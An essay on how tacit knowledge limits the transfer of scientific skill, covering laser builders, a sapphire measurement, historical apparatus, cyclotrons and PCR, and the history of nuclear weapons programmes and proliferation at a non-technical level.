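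Visits offer better evidence, although people held things back during them too. One physicist complained that his hosts had been very cautious and had not shown him how they damaged mirrors with the beam. The same laboratory let Collins see the apparatus, presumably because a sociologist was no competitor. Another scientist said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Still, nobody reported being refused a visit outright, and Collins found no evidence that British laboratories were keeping the laser's design secret for military or commercial reasons. The argument rests mainly on the inductance and the electrodes, because people could not have been hiding what they did not know themselves.

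Once somebody had noticed that the lead should be kept short and that the electrodes did not need very accurate machining, though, anyone could have written each detail down in a sentence. Both are relational tacit knowledge in Collins's later classification. The telephone calls also suggest that such knowledge could be put into words, since the people who answered could help only by talking. The 1974 paper counts calls and visits together as contact, so it cannot show how much the builders gained from visiting in person.

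Visitors to laboratories with working lasers may also have gained some confidence. Origin's physicists had built their first laser despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not work, and a visitor to another laboratory was particularly impressed by a design because he had seen it running. One British group, which joined the field too late for the sample, built what looked to them like an exact copy of a successful laser. It did not work, they could not explain why, and they gave up. They may have lacked know-how or just stopped too soon.

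Collins never claimed that building the laser from published sources was impossible. He allowed that a laboratory might reinvent it without reading the literature, and two came fairly close. Grimbledon and a French laboratory had double-discharge lasers no more than six months after Origin, though the simpler version had apparently not occurred to either of them. Collins does include Grimbledon among the laboratories that learned from others. Even so, that lag and the six months lost over the electrodes suggest that missing know-how delayed competent physicists more than it stopped them. They were also working on a cheap device that they could keep adjusting until it fired, whereas builders limited to a few attempts would have had a harder time.

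Collins's sample was small, and he said it was not typical of science. He thought it was probably unusually favourable to his argument, because the field was too new for physicists to have learned the relevant know-how as students, and because much of that know-how was visible in the apparatus. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, examines the evidence for Collins's ideas more generally, and questions some of his examples and the conclusions he drew from them.

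His later accounts are also tidier than the original. In the 2018 interview he calls it "a very clean result". He says everyone with a working laser had spent time with someone else who had one, and those whose lasers did not work had not. But in the 1974 paper, some learners failed after visits and others got help by telephone. In 2021 he told Physics Today that the journals contained "very good information" on how to build the laser, whereas in 1974 he had written that the publications seemed to contain no significant information. The difference matters because someone who fails with good instructions probably lacks something unwritten, while someone who fails with deliberately thin ones may only lack the details that were left out. Both descriptions could be fair, since the later articles were better than the early ones.

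One of the later articles could have provided a much stronger test. Published in the *Review of Scientific Instruments* shortly before Collins published, it was unusually detailed, with scale drawings, electrical layouts, coordinates, photographs, part numbers, and instructions for making the tool needed to machine the electrodes. An American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it. The physicists began by telephoning the authors to check that the printed tolerances were correct. After the call, they decided to have the electrodes made from graphite instead of aluminium and to contract the work out.

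Collins wrote in 1974 that the outcome of the American attempt should be interesting. Commoncog quotes a passage from his 2010 book in which he lists papers with machining instructions and part numbers among those that had not been enough to build the laser, but he does not say there how the American attempt turned out. Even a success would not have shown that the article was sufficient, because the builders had already telephoned its authors.

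## How skill with instruments travels and gets built into equipment

In the late 1990s Collins looked more closely at what scientists learn from laboratory visits. He followed physicists at Glasgow University who were trying to repeat the Russian sapphire measurement behind his 2001 list.

### Twenty years behind Moscow

The physicists wanted to know how long a sapphire crystal rings, as a bell does when someone strikes it. They express this as the quality factor, Q:

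Q = 2π × (energy stored in the vibration) / (energy lost in one cycle)

A crystal with a high Q loses little energy in each cycle, so it rings for a long time at a very pure pitch. If it vibrates f times a second, the size of the vibration halves after about 0.22 × Q/f seconds. Q mattered because physicists were considering sapphire mirrors for gravitational wave detectors, where a purer pitch means less noise.

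For about 20 years a team at Moscow State University, led by Vladimir Braginsky, had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about 5 × 10⁷. At 40,000 vibrations a second, roughly the pitch of these small crystals, the Moscow figure means that the vibration takes about 37 minutes to halve, and the best Western figure means less than five. (Collins writes of ringing times of tens of years, apparently because he took Q for a number of seconds.)

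Western physicists had some reason to doubt the Russians. Few of them knew the Moscow group personally, and one told Collins that its experiments involved a great deal of "black magic". The crystals might also have been special. The early Russian work on sapphire was for gyroscopes in cruise missiles, and the Russians let people think that they had crystals developed for the military. But the result broke no physical law, and mistakes in this experiment nearly always make Q too low. Energy can leak out of a crystal unnoticed in many ways, but hardly anything can accidentally feed energy in at the right frequency.

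To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, clamps the ends of the thread above it and pumps the air out of the chamber around it. An electric field sets the crystal ringing, and a laser tracks the vibration as it dies away. The crystal loses energy to the thread, the clamp and the remaining air, and the skill lies in keeping these losses small.

### What a week at the bench passed on

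In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not get a high Q in either place. The first thing the Glasgow physicists gained was trust in the Moscow figures, which came after a few days of watching the Russians work.

The Glasgow group continued to trust Checkhov even after they failed to confirm one of his claims. He had left them a piece of sapphire that he said had a high Q. They spent three weeks on it, trying 20 different suspensions, and never measured a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said. Collins remarks that people would treat such a sequence as almost disproving a paranormal claim. The Glasgow leader did not doubt Checkhov, because he had watched him work at Glasgow's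 own apparatus and correctly predict which changes would improve or worsen the reading. This was decent evidence of Checkhov's skill, though not direct evidence about sapphire.

Checkhov came back in June 1999 with another crystal. After a week of work the group measured a Q of over 10⁸, the first such result in the West. The group also got a similar value from American-grown sapphire, so the Russians' success did not depend on special crystals. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

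The group's leader said they had mainly learned patience. If several runs in a morning gave the same Q, they used to accept it as the crystal's true value. Checkhov would go on for days, changing things by tiny amounts, before he believed such a number. Trust and patience support each other, since people only keep going if they think there is something to find. Another physicist told Collins that getting a helium-neon laser to work takes so much patience that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew it could.

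Checkhov also showed the Glasgow group that they didn't need their best vacuum for every run. They had been pumping air out for two and a half hours before each one. He pumped for half as long, accepted a vacuum ten or a hundred times worse, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement. He also hung the crystal from a very short thread, which is less likely to vibrate in sympathy with the crystal, so fewer set-ups were wasted. The Russians had published a diagram with a very short thread in a 1985 book, but Collins notes that a reader could easily take it for a schematic drawing.

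He watched the clamp and the thread most closely. Glasgow had used steel piano wire, and he replaced it with fine Chinese silk. The thread also needed grease. The Russians' book mentions this, and even suggests pork fat, but nobody can put the right amount into words. With too much grease the crystal wobbles, and with too little the thread sticks and slips. Checkhov had two ways of applying it. One was to rub lard into a thicker thread, hang the crystal from it briefly to leave a faint ring of grease, and then rehang the crystal on the fine thread. The other was to draw the fine thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists took up the ear method, found that only some of them had suitable skin, and began to record in their notebook whose grease was on which thread.

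*A little knowledge* (2014), a Nature editorial on tacit knowledge, presents the greased thread as the answer to the mystery, found by Western physicists after years of struggling with various lubricants. The thread plays a smaller part in Collins's account. Checkhov used lard and skin grease interchangeably, and the group also changed its thread, clamping and pumping and, above all, became more persistent. Nobody tested these changes one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributed.

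Most of these details would fit in a letter, as with the laser. The judgment about grease is harder to convey in writing. One Glasgow physicist looked at the band on the crystal before a run, thought there was not quite enough grease, and got a slightly low Q. Nature mentions a journal that requires scientists to film their methods. A film would have shown the short thread at once, but a viewer would still need practice to tell a good band of grease from a poor one. Collins proposed that scientists publish how hard an experiment was, so that readers would know how long to persist before blaming the original result. His invented example reports 17 months and about 165 runs before the first success, and around seven runs for each new sample after that.

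Personal contact was probably not necessary. An Australian group said in a brief report in July 1999 that it had matched the Russian results independently, using tungsten wire. But this came after two decades in which several capable groups had failed.

### The experimenters' regress and the air pump

The Glasgow physicists could treat a higher Q as a better measurement because errors lower Q. Experimenters who have no such sign of a good measurement can get caught in the experimenters' regress, as the builders of gravitational wave detectors did. Nobody can fully specify the skill needed to use a new instrument, so no checklist can confirm that someone has used it well. Getting the correct result would normally confirm this, but the experimenters disagree about what the correct result is. Each side can therefore say the other's instrument is faulty, and a further experiment raises the same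 question about another instrument.

In *Leviathan and the Air-Pump*, the historians Shapin and Schaffer applied this to Robert Boyle's air pump, finished in 1659, which drew air out of a large glass vessel called the receiver. Boyle published a long description so that others could build one, but few people did, and according to Shapin and Schaffer nobody managed it from the text alone. The Dutch natural philosopher Christiaan Huygens saw the pump at work in London in the spring of 1661 and built his own that autumn. He was also with the group that built one in Paris in 1663. Otto von Guericke in Germany and the Florentine academy had full written accounts but built no such pump, though Guericke already had one of his own design and may not have wanted another. Cost also put people off, and Huygens's brother left the project because of it.

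Huygens wanted to show that his pump was better than Boyle's. One test was to stand a tube of water upside down in a dish inside the receiver. The air in the receiver holds the water up, so the water should fall as the pump removes the air. In December 1661 he tried this with water he had left in the vacuum for hours to remove dissolved air, and to his astonishment it stayed up however long he pumped. When he let a small bubble into the tube, the water fell.

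Huygens concluded that the water would stay up only in a good pump, an effect historians call anomalous suspension. Boyle concluded that the Dutch pump had left enough air behind to hold the water up. For a year and a half, each man could take the result as evidence that his own pump was better. The English could not produce the effect, but their failure proved little because their pump leaked and they kept rebuilding it. One of Huygens's correspondents wondered whether London water differed from Dutch water.

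The effect appeared in London only in July 1663, when Huygens was there, and even then the first attempt failed. Shapin and Schaffer argue that this is how the English came to accept it as a fact. Boyle agreed that the water had stayed up, but not that the receiver had been empty. In a footnote, Shapin and Schaffer list the causes that a modern physicist would consider, such as attraction between water and glass, surface tension and leftover air, which was Boyle's explanation. The list does not include the subtle new fluid that Huygens had proposed.

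Boyle had suggested a partial way out of this regress. He wanted a gauge inside the receiver, such as a small bladder that would swell as the pressure dropped, to measure the vacuum independently of the water's behavior. Huygens replied that he had already used bladders and had seen the effect more than thirty times. Still, a gauge gave the two sides something to argue about other than the disputed result, and people who face a regress today can look for a similar check.

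Relying on trained people can also make a replication less convincing. *Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer, Leviathan and the air-pump*, a review of the book, observes that a replication is suspect when the copies work only for people who practised on the original. Someone who learns a technique at another person's bench may also learn that person's mistakes. The Glasgow result is less open to this objection because measurement errors rarely make Q appear too high.

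### Joule's unnamed assistant

Even after all the experts have died, a historian can rebuild the apparatus and see what goes wrong. Otto Sibum, a physicist turned historian, did this with James Joule's experiment to measure how much work it takes to produce a given amount of heat. Falling weights turned a paddle wheel in a container of water, and Joule measured how much the water warmed. The temperature changes were very small, since by his figures a one-pound weight has to fall about 772 feet to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit.

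Sibum describes his attempt to repeat Joule's experiment in an interview, UABDivulga's *Science is better understood through the engagement with its objects* (2013). He found that he needed extraordinary skill with thermometers, because he had to follow the temperature of both the room and the water. He also found that one person could not do the experiment alone, because somebody strong had to wind the weights back up quickly. An untrained helper would sweat and give off enough body heat to spoil the reading. Joule's publication mentions no assistant, but Sibum thinks Joule may have brought a worker from his father's brewery.

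Joule seems to have learned to measure so well at the brewery. Brewers needed exact temperatures as they moved to large-scale production, and the government wanted accurate figures to tax the alcohol. For many years, Joule had spent eight hours a day among people whom Sibum considers the real experts in thermometry. An instrument maker supplied him with a thermometer more sensitive than any other in Britain. Physicists who read his paper without that background would have lacked skills that many brewers took for granted.

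Sibum says that no one else could have done Joule's experiment, which is more than a replica can establish. He acknowledges that his troubles were not necessarily Joule's. A modern physicist may have to relearn things that were ordinary in 1840s Manchester. But the body heat and the winding would have been problems for anyone.

### From Berkeley's students to machines for sale

Skill can also move from people into equipment. Ernest Lawrence developed the cyclotron at Berkeley in the early 1930s. It accelerates charged particles along a widening spiral between the poles of a magnet. His group published many papers about it, but Dennis writes that other builders often made no progress without one of Lawrence's students. When Merle Tuve, a leading experimental physicist in Washington, decided to build a cyclotron, he brought in a Berkeley graduate.

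*The Headmaster and His School*, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's own history, reports that almost every laboratory with a cyclotron in 1939 had a direct tie to Berkeley. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot tried to manage alone, made mistakes in designing the magnet, and had to ask Berkeley for help. Japanese physicists reproduced everything they had seen at Berkeley, including the makeshift repairs. Copying everything is a sensible policy for visitors who can't yet tell which details matter.

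A short article was enough for scientists to repeat a discovery when they already had the skill and only needed to know what to look for. In 1934 Joliot and Irène Joliot-Curie announced that aluminium stayed radioactive after they stopped bombarding it. The Berkeley cyclotron had for some time been making substances that were much more radioactive, but nobody expected the effect or had set the counters to detect it. Lawrence and his students repeated the discovery within half an hour of reading about it.

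The early cyclotrons needed constant nursing. The physicists sealed the vacuum tank with wax, which cracked, and they could spend days hunting for a leak. They named the recurring ones after whoever had found them, such as "Henry's hole". Over a few years they replaced much of this skill with better parts and explicit knowledge:

- Rubber gaskets, fitted to the enlarged machine of 1937, made leaks much less of a trial.
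- Robert Wilson's calculations explained a good deal of what the builders had been doing by feel.
- Luis Alvarez tried out the next magnet on a scale model instead of adjusting the full-sized one.
- William Brobeck, an engineer who volunteered after learning that the laboratory had never heard of preventive maintenance, drew up the plans for the larger machine, and a shipyard built its main parts.

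Companies can now buy a synchrotron, a later kind of accelerator, for industrial work such as making computer chips.

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA, went the same way. Each cycle of heating and cooling can at best double the number of copies, so if a fraction e of the strands copy successfully each time, n cycles multiply the DNA by

(1 + e)ⁿ.

Thirty perfect cycles of PCR would make about a billion copies of one DNA molecule, but at 80 per cent success per cycle they would make only about 45 million. These compounding losses probably help explain why the method was unreliable at first. Dennis says that each laboratory used to have one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Laboratories now buy a machine, and their staff learn to use it instead of studying with Kary Mullis, who invented PCR.

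### What a black box removes and what it adds

Black-boxing a technique means building the skill into a device that people without the skill can use. The manufacturer makes many of the choices that a novice would get wrong. A cyclotron crew with gaskets doesn't need to be skilled at sealing with wax, and a PCR user doesn't need to time the heating and cooling by hand. The know-how then spreads through sales of the device instead of through visits. The manufacturer's staff still need the skill, but far fewer people have to learn it.

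Users need other skills instead: preparing samples that suit the machine, noticing when a plausible reading is wrong, and keeping it running. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory describes how physicists elsewhere who hurried to do experiments with their cyclotrons kept running into breakdowns they could not readily repair. At Berkeley, better reliability also created work. By the summer of 1937 the cyclotron was running around the clock, mainly to supply biologists with radioactive material. The laboratory had to organise crews, shifts and maintenance, and physicists who were used to improvising had to work with engineers.

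Buyers of equipment, whether hospitals or weapons programmes, also come to depend on the seller for whatever the manual leaves out, and so do buyers of software that replaces a person's skill. People also stop teaching old techniques they no longer need. When Sibum asked the physics workshop at the University of Oldenburg to build replicas for his students, the craftsmen, who made equipment for current research, told him they no longer knew how some of the old parts had been made. UABDivulga reports that they rediscovered several lost techniques over the following months. For one eighteenth-century electrical device, the students needed a particular resin mixture that no scientific supplier could provide, and they eventually got it from a local violin maker.

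## Nuclear weapons: what plans and reports did not supply

The American government published a history of the first atomic bomb project in 1945, and a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of one of the weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that building a bomb was still hard for countries that had such documents and could produce the materials, partly because the work depended on tacit knowledge.

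### Los Alamos outgrows its plan

By early 1943 physicists knew most of the nuclear physics they needed for an atomic bomb. That April the theorist Robert Serber summarised it in five lectures for the first recruits to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that was to design the bomb. His audience could have concluded that only the details remained. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, had written in May 1942 that three experienced people and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The physicist Eugene Wigner expected the design to be easy once the fissile material was available. John Manley's first plan for the laboratory, in the autumn of 1942, had room for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged it only slightly.

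Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, roughly seventy times Manley's total. Some of the growth came from a decision to process material at the laboratory instead of elsewhere, but most came from practical jobs that had looked simple in advance. Los Alamos hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were good at handling tiny samples. In 1944 it had to abandon a design it had been counting on, and Oppenheimer nearly resigned. The laboratory had started out rather like a university physics department, but it became a large organisation in which most people had one narrow task.

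This shows that nuclear physics was not enough, but the missing knowledge need not have been tacit. Some of it consisted of facts that nobody had measured yet. Some may have been explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy and engineering, that the physicists had not read. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the historical record suggests that tacit knowledge was missing, but they concede that the historians who wrote it were not asking whether the knowledge was tacit or explicit.

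Geoffrey Taylor's contribution is better evidence. The Los Alamos theorists were exceptionally talented, but their work on one central problem was too formal and mathematical. Taylor, who came with the British delegation, had spent decades on problems of that type. Most of the simple physical intuitions the theorists needed reportedly came from conversations with him. They almost certainly had the mathematics already, so he probably added a sense of which parts of it mattered.

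### Ten years to train a designer

During the war, women at Los Alamos, many of them scientists' wives, did much of the arithmetic on hand-operated calculators, with each woman performing one operation and passing the result on. By the late 1980s the designers had programs of 100,000 to a million lines, which they called codes, and access to some of the fastest computers in the world, but they still needed human judgment.

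One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that nobody could write down all the relevant equations, let alone solve them. Another estimate was that the computer codes explained 95 per cent of the physics at best, and sometimes only half. Designers thought a prediction pretty good if the measured yield, the energy the explosion released, came within 25 per cent of it. Between 10 and 30 per cent of American nuclear tests were meant to check the designers' understanding rather than a particular weapon. Even a correct prediction did not show that the model behind it was right, because several different models could fit the same result, and a designer could not tell which would fail in other circumstances.

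So designers relied on a feel for which parts of a code to trust and which changes to a weapon would matter. A newcomer with a suitable background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, while another put the later figure at about seventy. (Dennis gives fifty as the number at the height of the Cold War, which is lower than the peak that MacKenzie and Spinardi report.)

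One designer tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook but could not, because it was "too dynamic". His attempt bears on the economists' argument that people leave knowledge unwritten when writing it down costs too much. He failed even though he had the motive and the security clearance, and future recruits would have been his readers. This was only one person's attempt, and a better writer might have got further.

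Designers made many of these judgments as a group. Younger designers took their computer results to senior colleagues for review, and competition for tests was fierce. A designer at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a nuclear test, and that he had seen men in tears over the reaction to theirs. In the late 1980s the production plants also sent Livermore 150 to 200 reports a month on nicked or scratched parts for each weapon system, and designers there had to decide whether the damage mattered. The laser builders faced a similar question about their electrodes, with less at stake, and no general rule seems to have settled it.

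These witnesses had something to gain, because the laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear testing. It helped their case to say that only people who had run tests could be trusted with the weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi have a fair answer to this charge of self-interest. The minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgment, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their codes.

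The testimony has another limit, which the paper does not address. All but the oldest interviewees had spent their careers on highly refined weapons with small margins for error, and some of them said older and simpler designs left much more room for error. The ten years of training are therefore weak evidence of what a country needs to build its first bomb.

### The countries that followed

The spread of nuclear weapons can be used to test whether tacit knowledge mattered, without relying on anyone's opinion of their own skill. If it did, newcomers without long contact with experienced people could have needed as long as the Americans to build a bomb, and an attempt to copy an existing design might have produced a different weapon.

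The dates below come from MacKenzie and Spinardi. The first atomic bombs relied on splitting atomic nuclei (fission), while a thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, gets much of its energy from joining them (fusion).

| Country | Start of programme | First atomic test | Years taken | First thermonuclear test | Years between the two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | 7 |
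| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 1967 | 3 |

All four later programmes took longer than the American one to reach an atomic test, although their staff knew from the start that a bomb could be built.

The Soviet bomb project had documents from the American project but nobody who had worked on it. The documents came from Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had worked at Los Alamos as a member of the British mission. Yuli Khariton, who led the work on the Soviet bomb, and a few trusted colleagues received them in the second half of 1945. They had begun their own design but decided it would be safer to copy the American one.

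The Soviet copy took four years, with Stalin's full support. Khariton named 70 people he wanted for the first Soviet design centre and had to explain why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that his staff had to do "all the same calculations and experiments" as the Americans. The scientists knew little about mass production, so in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer, General N. L. Dukhov, as Khariton's deputy. The finished device differed only slightly from the American one.

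Khariton's account should be discounted somewhat. He had reason to give his own team more credit than a spy. The Soviet Union also had to build an entire atomic industry, which would have taken years however much the designers knew. Some of the repeated experiments may have been checks, since the team couldn't be sure the stolen papers were right. And the documents did save some effort, because they gave the team enough confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had.

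More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles, before a 1946 American law ended the collaboration. They had left their written records behind, as agreed. When Britain began its own project in 1947, the former Los Alamos staff compiled a working manual from memory. Fuchs was especially helpful because his spying had given him an outstanding memory of the work, and he had also taken papers with him. The team hoped the manual would let them duplicate the American bomb without repeating "all the laborious Los Alamos work".

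The work took five years. In 1944 British planners had imagined a postwar atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, covering reactors as well as weapons. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons. The veterans could list the parts of the bomb and explain how it worked, but none of them had been involved in everything, and they sometimes knew what a finished part should be like without knowing how to make one. They also lacked some explicit knowledge, and had to repeat experiments whose numerical results were still in America. They had to invent some assembly techniques, which the women on the production staff then had to practise and perfect. They did not build an exact copy either. William Penney, who led the project, decided in 1950 to change the design for safety reasons,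 and his team changed it again the next year.

Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, despite having more contact with experienced people. Priority and money could easily account for the difference, since other parts of the British government were reluctant to release skilled staff and the country had less to spend on producing the material. Still, the comparison does not suggest that a few veterans are decisive in the way that a visit to a working laboratory seemed to be for laser builders. A bomb project needs so many skills that twenty people can have only some of them.

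Livermore comes closer to a fair test of what documents alone could supply, since it was in the same country as Los Alamos and could draw on the same stock of fissile material. The laboratory opened in September 1952, and staff with the right clearance could consult all of Los Alamos's diagrams and data. Few of the staff had ever designed a nuclear weapon. The core of the group was about forty people from Berkeley, half of them physicists with recent doctorates. Resentment between the two laboratories made it harder for them to work together in person.

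Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, failed. The first left the tower that had held the device standing. Staff tried to pull the tower down with a jeep, but Los Alamos photographers arrived in time to photograph it. A third test, in April 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected energy, and the laboratory first succeeded in March 1955.

Dennis treats this as an excellent example of how a lack of tacit knowledge hinders even competent people with full access to classified information. The example is weaker than it looks, because Livermore had decided not to copy Los Alamos. Its first two devices used an unfamiliar approach that might have failed no matter who tried it. A more experienced team might have foreseen the trouble, but nobody can tell from the outcome alone.

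France and China had little to copy. The French scientists who took part in the American project had worked on materials, not weapons. By 1957 the French programme employed more than 750 people, not counting those producing plutonium, and this number tripled within two years. The Soviet Union promised China a prototype but broke the promise. It trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers, but its weapons designers gave so little away that their hosts remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". The Chinese effort involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants who learned to prospect for uranium and refine it. Both countries reinvented most of what they needed, which shows that determined newcomers can do this and roughly how much effort it takes.

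### Pakistan, Iraq and the purchase of equipment

American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that had worked in a test. The Pakistanis reportedly still needed several years to master it. One official compared the design to a cake recipe, which does not guarantee that a cook's first cake will turn out well. According to press reports that Dennis cites, China also supplied enough uranium for two bombs in 1982. He thinks the design and uranium did little to speed Pakistan up. If the reports are accurate, this is one of the few cases in which a newcomer had both the design and the material, so a lack of either cannot explain the delay. But the programme was secret, and outsiders know little about what Pakistan received or how hard it tried to use it.

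Iraq's nuclear weapons programme offers evidence on whether money and modern equipment can replace skill. It began in the mid-1970s, and international inspectors examined it in detail after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had a fairly large technically trained workforce, had searched the literature thoroughly, and had bought computer programs and specialised equipment from companies in at least seven countries. By 1991 it had produced at least five designs. An American weapons designer judged that each improved on the last but that all were primitive. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an assessment that the programme's weak point was a shortage of skilled people.

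Lack of skill was only one of the things holding Iraq's programme back. An Israeli air raid had disabled its main reactor in 1981, and other governments intercepted some of its purchases. Dennis adds that foreign intelligence agencies misjudged the Iraqis' skill because they expected Iraq to start where other states had left off, rather than repeat the wartime American effort. He doubts that Libya could have used the complete weapons complex that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently offered to sell it. Even if Khan had delivered the complex, Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skill needed to run it.

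Governments have worried that other countries would get around this problem by recruiting foreign scientists. After 1991 the United States funded civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their expertise abroad. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, points out that the feared exodus never came. She found that successful programmes almost never gave foreigners important jobs. They sent their own scientists to foreign laboratories early on, often for training in civilian nuclear power, and then brought them home to teach others. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one later ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Board.

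The training abroad that Carrigan describes complicates MacKenzie and Spinardi's account of countries that succeeded without personal contact, by which they meant contact with people who had designed a working bomb. Carrigan's scientists had mostly learned related skills, which may be all that a capable team needs to work out the rest. But Iraq and Iran also sent people abroad, so the training did not guarantee success.

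### First tests that worked

As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could discover, every country's first nuclear test had succeeded, even in countries whose designers had never met anyone with experience. They were writing in 1995, before North Korea's first test in 2006. They acknowledge that this record counts against a strong version of their view that tacit knowledge was crucial. The laser builders of the 1970s often failed at the first attempt, although their device was far simpler and they had the chance to visit a working one.

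The two situations differ in how expensive a failure was. Fissile material took so much money and so many people to produce that no government had reason to economise on design. Programmes spent years on calculations and non-nuclear experiments before they risked any of it. A successful first test may therefore mean that the designers had already acquired the know-how, at great expense. Livermore, the newcomer that failed, did not have to make its own material. This reading fits the facts, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a failed test and a success after long preparation would both support it.

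Another difficulty in the table is that three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to thermonuclear weapons did so faster than the Americans had, and France took only a year longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge probably matters less at that stage, where their interviewees were also more confident of what they could calculate. American scientists had also lost time to doubts about whether a hydrogen bomb was possible, while everyone after them knew that it was.

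The knowledge that something is possible is explicit and very easy to pass on. The Soviet Union made its modest research effort its top priority in 1945, after the Americans had used the bomb. Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade the French that a country of their size could afford to try. China's test in 1964 showed poorer countries that a country did not have to be highly industrialised to build the bomb.

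The durations in the table are also hard to interpret. Each national programme had to produce fissile material as well as design a weapon, and the dates do not separate the two jobs. A country that took nine years may have spent most of them waiting for fissile material. Urgency, money and the skills a country already had also affected the time taken, so MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to estimate how long the design work took. Their evidence on staff numbers and repeated experiments is more useful, because it concerns the design teams.

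### Three young physicists and a library

Livermore tried to measure separately how hard the design was. In the spring of 1964 it asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources. Four countries had the bomb by then, and the laboratory wanted to know what an unspecified further country, the "Nth", could do. The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified papers on the Nth Country Experiment, reports that the project was meant to last a year but ran for three. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The work took about three person-years.

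The organisers tried hard to keep their own tacit knowledge out of the project. The three men could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because a designer who heard their ideas might give something away by looking surprised. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), when the men wanted to know how an experiment would turn out, they described it on paper, and anonymous weapons designers worked out the result and sent it back.

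Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966, and the laboratory held a hypothetical test the following April. They then toured government agencies, presenting their work in the style of a television news programme. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them only after their last briefing at Livermore that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. A State Department announcement also called the design workable.

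Two of the laboratory's reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, were less sure. They wrote in the official report that Livermore's codes disagreed with some of the young physicists' figures, and that the physicists' confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. The Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) also cites the historian Alex Wellerstein, who noticed that the report never implies that anyone except the designers expected the weapon to perform as planned. Censors have removed most of the report's technical content, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

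Even if Frank was right, the experiment shows less than people often think. Nautilus concludes that scientific know-how was not what limited a country's chances. But the three men produced only a design on paper, and nobody built it. They assumed that factories, workshops and several hundred staff existed, and these had given the Soviet and British teams many of their troubles. Real newcomers would also have had to carry out the experiments themselves, with instruments they might not yet know how to use. Dobson and his colleagues instead received answers from some of the best designers in the world, and even in writing, those answers carried some of Livermore's know-how.

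Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, since the participants were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates and the laboratory had chosen them for their ability to do independent research. He also thought understanding was much harder to transfer than a set of blueprints. Still, judging from the surviving record, I think the experiment shows that the basic design was within reach of a very small and capable group by the 1960s. This weakens the argument for tacit knowledge based on the ten-year apprenticeships at Livermore.

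### Small teams and stolen plans

The strongest challenge to the importance of tacit knowledge comes from the production of fissile material, which MacKenzie and Spinardi treated separately. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, in some twenty countries. He argues that nearly any state can now develop a basic one without foreign help. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says his group spoke to technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, and that the technological barrier slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. More than a dozen countries had developed the technology independently.

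The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its peak. Kemp writes, in an article quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to supply one bomb a year. If he is right, the large numbers of people at Los Alamos and in China are a poor guide to what later programmes needed, at least for enrichment.

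Kemp's cases suggest that ordinary engineers in many countries had gained enough tacit knowledge to build centrifuges, or could gain it quickly by trial and error. They do not show that the work takes no tacit knowledge. Carrigan describes how Iranian engineers, whom nobody had warned about the problem, lost a number of machines and probably weeks of work before they traced the cause to a habit of the technicians who assembled the machines.

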